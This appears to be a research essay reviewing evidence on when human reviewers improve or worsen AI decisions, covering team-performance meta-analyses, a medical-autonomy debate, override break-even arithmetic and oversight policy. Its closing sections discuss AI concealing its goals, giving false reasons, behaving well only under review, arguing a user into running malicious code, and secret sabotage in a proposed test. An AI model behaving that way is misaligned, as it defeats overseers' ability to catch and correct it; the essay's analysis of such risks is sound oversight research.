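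In one group of experiments in the collection, people with an AI's help did worse than the AI alone on one task and better on another, though the AI was equally accurate on both. It was right 73% of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. People alone were right 55% of the time on reviews and 81% on birds. With the AI's help they reached 69% on reviews and 90% on birds, which was 17 points above the AI alone. The AI got 27 birds in every 100 wrong, so people must have corrected at least 17 of those mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust an AI's answer.

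The results behind these averages varied widely between experiments, and whether the human or the AI did better alone explains only some of the variation. Some participants were doctors, but others were students or paid online workers. Comparing each team with the better of two noisy scores also makes teams look slightly worse than they were.

### What newer studies add

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, human-AI teams again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35). Only 54 experiments had tested the AI alone, and leaving out eight unusual ones reduced the loss to 0.20. The researchers checked the agents' work on just 30 papers at each stage. The average loss therefore persists with newer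 systems. But when the paper compares cases where the AI was better alone with cases where the person was, it reports a clear difference only in the gain over unaided people, so it adds little to the finding that a person makes a stronger AI worse.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) attributes the 2024 result partly to how researchers run these experiments. The typical participant judged 30 cases in one session, with no practice, and never learned the right answers. Only ten of the 74 studies behind the analysis included feedback. When the AI gave explanations, teams tended to beat the better of the human or the AI alone if participants received feedback (*g* = 0.30), but did clearly worse if they received none (*g* = −0.31).

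No study varied feedback on purpose, and the gain with feedback is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. It is still plausible that feedback improves overrides, since nobody can learn when to distrust a system without finding out when it was wrong. Reviewers will learn less from feedback as systems improve. A reviewer who checks 1,000 verdicts from a system that errs once in 1,000 will learn mainly to agree with it.

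Two studies from 2026 tested tasks closer to overseeing AI, such as checking facts and detecting deception. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) compared people with GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model that was about 19 percentage points more accurate. People were right where the AI was wrong on 8.9% of questions, which implies that the AI was right where people were wrong on about 28%. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ et al., 2026) found a smaller gap on another set of tasks. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time and the AI 65.3%. Only the people were right on 12.7% of items, and only the AI was right on 15.5%.

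From these figures, the break-even ratio for always taking the people's answer over the AI's is about 1.2 in Shi and colleagues' study (15.5 / 12.7) and about 3 in Xu and colleagues' study (28 / 8.9). The tasks and the people differed between the studies, so the AI's larger lead in the second may not be the only reason for its higher ratio. The AI was wrong about a third of the time in both studies, so neither shows what happens when it is almost always right.

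In the study by Shi and colleagues, someone who always knew which answer to choose could have reached 78%, far above either source alone. None of the selection methods they tried came close to that. Across 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and type of help, even the best method for each combination averaged 0.3 points worse than always using the better source.

### The argument for AI without a doctor

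In August 2026, the medical journal *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They argue that language models already match or beat doctors at taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines and managing chronic disease. Once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, they say, a doctor who corrects it will probably make care worse. They cite the 2024 pooled analysis, research on people's distrust of algorithms, signs that doctors lose skill when they work with AI, and chess. They expect AI to be ready to work autonomously in "some, maybe many" medical workflows by 2030.

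Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and that Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* attacks JAMA for publishing the Khoslas.

Their interests don't make the argument wrong, but they are a reason to check which studies it counts. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), the essay dismisses a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. That is reasonable in a forecast, but by the same standard the 2024 pooled analysis should count for less, since its experiments appeared before mid-2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI.

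The essay includes several caveats. Most of its evidence comes from simulated cases, and liability, regulation and payment rules make it hard to test AI alone on real patients. A few recent studies found that doctors did as well as AI or better, and language models remain unpredictable when testers try to provoke errors. The essay also makes an exception for radiology, where it says AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians.

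Eric Topol, a cardiologist who writes about medical AI, objected that the claim "remains unproven" without real-world studies (Southwick, 2026, *Ezekiel Emanuel*). In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji adds that better performance on a task doesn't guarantee healthier patients. In a randomised trial at Kenyan primary care clinics, a language model improved the written diagnoses and treatment plans, but treatment failed just as often. The trial tested AI as an aid to clinicians, so it doesn't directly contradict the essay, but it shows that scores on written cases may predict little about patients' outcomes.

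Even if AI alone is better than doctors, adding a doctor won't necessarily make the results worse. In the GPT-4 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored almost as high as the AI alone. *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, in The Brighter Side of News, describes another study in which doctors with a chatbot matched the chatbot alone on difficult treatment decisions. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten clinical studies and found that doctors with a language model did not always do better than the model alone. Only two of the ten studies could be pooled on diagnostic accuracy, and the result was too uncertain to favor either.

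Chess supports the essay's argument less than the essay suggests. The essay says AI alone had surpassed the best human–AI teams by 2017, but the two were about level in that year's tournament. A chess engine also has complete information about the position, so its human partner has no facts to add, whereas a doctor can learn more by examining the patient, noticing that he is confused about his tablets, or phoning his daughter.

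The essay is most persuasive about what happens as AI improves. Emanuel told Southwick that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it are more likely to introduce an error than to find one. Whether that is true depends on how often doctors intervene and what evidence they act on.

### The same reviewer with a better system

In the earlier example, a system erred in 200 of 10,000 cases. The reviewer caught 30% of its errors and wrongly overturned 4.5% of its correct verdicts. If *e* is the share of verdicts the system gets wrong, *c* the share of wrong verdicts she overrules and *f* the share of right verdicts she overrules, then

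break-even ratio = (*f* / *c*) × (1 − *e*) / *e*.

Her skill determines *f* / *c*, which is 0.15. The rest depends only on the system.

| System's errors in 10,000 cases | Errors she catches | Correct verdicts she overturns | Override precision | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 600 | 360 | 63% | 0.6 |
| 200 | 60 | 440 | 12% | 7.3 |
| 10 | 3 | 450 | 0.7% | 150 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 450 | 0.07% | 1,500 |

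A system that makes ten errors in 10,000 cases is right 99.9% of the time, as in Emanuel's example. The reviewer is as good as before, but she now raises the number of errors from ten to about 457. Emanuel is right about a reviewer like this one, whose overrides do more good than harm only if a missed error is at least 150 times as bad as a wrongly overturned verdict.

Telling her to overrule less often won't help by itself. If she makes a tenth as many overrides but chooses them no better, she catches 0.3 errors and overturns 45 correct verdicts, and the ratio is still 150. She has to become more selective. Suppose she overrules only when she has separate evidence, such as a test result the system never received, and that she then catches two errors and overturns eight correct verdicts. Her break-even ratio falls to 4. The table counts each wrongly overturned verdict as one unit of harm:

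| Policy | Errors caught | Correct verdicts overturned | Harm if a missed error is 10 times as bad | Harm if it is 1,000 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody overrules | 0 | 0 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Reviewer overrules as before | 3 | 450 | 520 | 7,450 |
| Reviewer needs separate evidence | 2 | 8 | 88 | 8,008 |

If missing an error is ten times as bad as overturning a correct verdict, only the selective reviewer reduces harm. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the freer reviewer does better, because catching one more error outweighs overturning 442 more correct verdicts. The right amount of human intervention therefore depends on the stakes as well as the system's accuracy.

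Whether overrides are worthwhile also depends on how much harm the needless ones do. If overruling an AI agent only means holding its action for ten minutes while someone checks it, 450 needless overrides add 75 hours of delay, or 25 hours for each error caught. That much delay would be unreasonable if the agent were correcting spelling, but worth accepting if its commands could erase a hospital's records.

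The example assumes she still catches 30% of the errors. The real figure could be much lower, because developers tend to remove the obvious errors first. If she caught only 5% of the remaining errors, the ratio would rise to about 900. But some of the errors that remain are easy for people to see, like the ring of stones in Go after someone had pointed it out.

### When a weaker judge can still help

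A weaker judge's ability to improve a system depends on how much more likely she is to object when the system is wrong than when it is right. The reviewer in the example objects to 30% of wrong verdicts and 4.5% of right ones, so she is about 6.7 times as likely to object when the system is wrong. If the system errs once in 1,000 cases, her objection raises the odds that a verdict is wrong from 1:999 to only 6.7:999. To be right in half her overrides, she would need evidence about 1,000 times as likely when the system is wrong as when it is right.

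Physical evidence can be strong enough to justify overruling a highly capable AI, but a hunch never is. Examples of such evidence are a hip cast and the malicious code that the student Sinan Can Demir ran after an AI agent told him it was harmless. Neither example requires the person to be a better judge than the machine in general.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a related result with a mathematical model. The more a person's information overlaps with the AI's, the narrower the range of AI abilities at which the two together outperform either alone. If the AI is strong enough, people who use its advice imperfectly get the best results by letting it decide alone. The AI has to be stronger for this to hold when the person has information it lacks.

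People may also be useful because they make different mistakes from AI. Shi and colleagues found that people's errors correlated less with an AI's (0.41) than two AI models' errors did with each other (0.60), so a person can be a better second opinion than another model of the same quality. analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that mixed groups of people and AI did best at diagnosing written cases because the two make different mistakes. Such groups pool separate judgments, though, while a reviewer with the power to override usually sees the AI's answer first and has the last word.

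Average accuracy is also a poor guide when one kind of error is catastrophic. Suppose nine of the system's ten errors do 10 units of harm each and the tenth does 5,000. Without a reviewer, the total is 5,090. If a reviewer has a 30% chance of catching each error but wrongly overturns 450 verdicts, at 1 unit of harm each, expected harm falls to about 4,013, even though far fewer decisions are correct. If she has that 30% chance only with the ordinary errors and never catches the catastrophic one, expected harm rises to about 5,513. A trial that measures only how many errors reviewers catch on average doesn't show whether they can catch the catastrophic ones.

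An override can also cause a catastrophe. The Three Mile Island operators damaged a reactor by cutting back an emergency system that was working correctly. A right to override reduces the worst risks only if wrongly stopping the machine is much safer than wrongly letting it continue.

### Green's objection to mandatory oversight

Many laws respond to doubts about an algorithm by requiring a person to review its decisions. Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021; journal publication 2022) that this can make things worse. He says people can't reliably correct the algorithm's errors, but their presence reassures others that they will. An agency can then adopt an algorithm it should have rejected, and blame the reviewer if the algorithm does harm. Toro-Tobon and colleagues make a similar complaint about holding doctors responsible for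 medical AI's mistakes.

The record partly supports Green. Most probation officers' and bail judges' overrides made predictions worse, and the testers approved most of the planted dangerous commands, so their approval of an AI agent's work would have offered little protection. Australia's experience with its aged-care tool is also consistent with his point about scrutiny. After the government removed assessors' power to override the tool, the Ombudsman and the Senate examined the algorithm itself.

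But in that case, greater scrutiny did not quickly fix the tool, and in the meantime the assessors who had met the older people could no longer correct its errors immediately. Green's claim that people can't correct flawed algorithms is also too strong as a general rule. The child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania were less likely to follow miscalculated scores, even though nobody had told them about the fault.

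Others would keep human oversight and repair it. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes the views of the law professor Nicholson Price. He agrees that clinicians can't provide the oversight that current rules assume, because they are too rushed and too inclined to trust a machine. As a first step, he wants regulators and hospitals to define clinicians' role in the loop. A reviewer with a specific job, such as confirming that the scan belongs to the right patient, is at least easier to train and test than one who must guarantee safety.

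An agency can keep human review and still avoid the loophole Green describes by approving an algorithm only if it would be acceptable without reviewers, and counting any errors they catch as an added benefit. If the agency's case for the algorithm relies on reviewers, it should first test them by planting errors and counting how many they find. This would not address every concern, because an algorithm can be accurate and still carry out an unjust policy, which no reviewer of single cases can change.

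### Where the comparison with older machines breaks down

The radar at Thule reported an attack and gave a figure for its certainty. Unlike the radar, a language model can argue with someone who doubts it, as the AI agent did with Demir.

Help from an AI can weaken people's judgment even when nothing is trying to deceive them. Shi and colleagues gave some raters three possible answers from an AI, each with a short reason. On questions that the AI got wrong when it worked alone, unaided groups were right 36.7% of the time, while groups with help were right 20.6% of the time. A second kind of help, which broke the question into parts and filled in most of the answers, was associated with a similar drop in accuracy. Groups with help also recognised fewer unsafe plans by AI agents. The researchers did not form the groups at random, so other differences between them may have contributed.

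Older machines also had fixed goals that anyone could look up, such as keeping aircraft apart. Developers train a capable AI model without writing down everything it will try to do, and its stated reasons may not be its real ones. If it pursued something its operators didn't want, they would have good reason to overrule it, however accurate and capable it was.

Such a system might also make its errors where nobody was checking. Sunlight hits a satellite's sensor regardless of which officer is on duty, so past false alarms help predict future ones. But if a system behaved well under review and badly elsewhere, its past results would be misleading. A reviewer might catch 30% of planted errors and still miss all the ones that mattered.

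The available evidence on whether people can detect deception by an AI is mixed. In Shi and colleagues' study, the deception tasks had a relatively large share of items that unaided people got right and the AI got wrong. Xu and colleagues found that splitting a question into parts did not help people on such tasks, presumably because the parts concerned what a conversation was about, not whether the AI was deceiving anyone.

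In other ways a capable AI should be easier to supervise than a formula. Meehl's sociologist had no way to enter Professor X's broken leg into her equation, so she had to overrule it. A doctor can tell a language model what she has noticed and ask it to reconsider. If the model gives a better answer, she has used what she noticed without overriding the model. She still needs the right to overrule it when she can't put what she knows into words, or when she doubts that the model is trying to help.

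A capable AI may also flag the cases in which it is likely to be wrong, which would greatly lower the reviewer's break-even ratio. Suppose the system that errs ten times in 10,000 cases flags 100 cases as doubtful, and eight of its errors are among them. The original reviewer checks only those 100, catching errors and overturning correct verdicts at the same rates as before. On average she catches 2.4 errors and overturns about four correct verdicts, so her break-even ratio falls from 150 to about 1.7. She misses the other two errors because the system did not flag them.

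Current models don't flag their errors nearly that well. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini reported similar confidence whether it was right or wrong, and that combining its answers with people's based on confidence improved accuracy by only 0.4 points. Shi and colleagues found somewhat more useful signals. When a right answer and a wrong one were compared at random, Anthropic's Sonnet was more confident in the right one 73% of the time, and Google's Gemini 68%. Xu and colleagues credit *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) with a real gain from selecting cases by confidence and giving people targeted help, but it studied a narrower task, checking the facts in AI-written sentences.

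The radiologist experiment led one of its researchers, Pranav Rajpurkar, to propose a similar division of work. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, he suggests letting AI read the X-rays it is confident about and giving the rest to clinicians, who would see its advice only when they are unsure. AutoAnalysis offers some support for this approach, since teams in which people and AI handled different parts of a task came closer to outperforming both people alone and AI alone. The researchers stress that those experiments may have differed in other ways.

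### Predictions and how to refute them

The record supports several predictions about capable AI, each of which holds only under a stated condition. They are undated because they depend on how people use the systems.

- If an AI is clearly more accurate than its reviewers, and they see only what it sees and may overrule it in any case, their final decisions will be less accurate than the AI's own. Randomised trials with an AI-only group could refute this by showing that such reviewers repeatedly match or beat the AI in ordinary work.

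- If a system's error rate falls to a tenth and its reviewers' habits and information stay the same, the precision of their overrides will fall to roughly a tenth once errors are already rare. A hospital or software company could refute this with logs from before and after an upgrade. Steady precision would mean that the remaining errors were easier to recognise than the old ones.

- If an organisation allows overrides only on evidence the AI did not have or could not interpret, precision will be higher than under free discretion. The prediction fails if reviewers assigned at random to the stricter rule are right no more often when they overrule.

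- If an AI argues for its verdicts and reviewers can't check its claims against anything else, they will correct fewer of its errors than reviewers who see the verdict alone. An experiment with planted errors would refute this if the arguments helped people reject more wrong verdicts without also rejecting more right ones.

- If an AI's doubts single out most of its errors, reviewing only the doubtful cases will do less harm than reviewing everything, except where a confident error could be catastrophic. Random checks of the unflagged cases could refute this by showing that full review would have prevented enough serious errors to outweigh the correct verdicts it overturned.

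- If a capable AI conceals what it is trying to do, people who approve its actions one at a time will stop few of its harmful ones unless they have evidence from outside the AI's own account. Developers could test this by training a model to sabotage its work secretly and giving reviewers only its actions and explanations. The prediction would be wrong if ordinary reviewers caught most of the sabotage while letting nearly all the honest work through.
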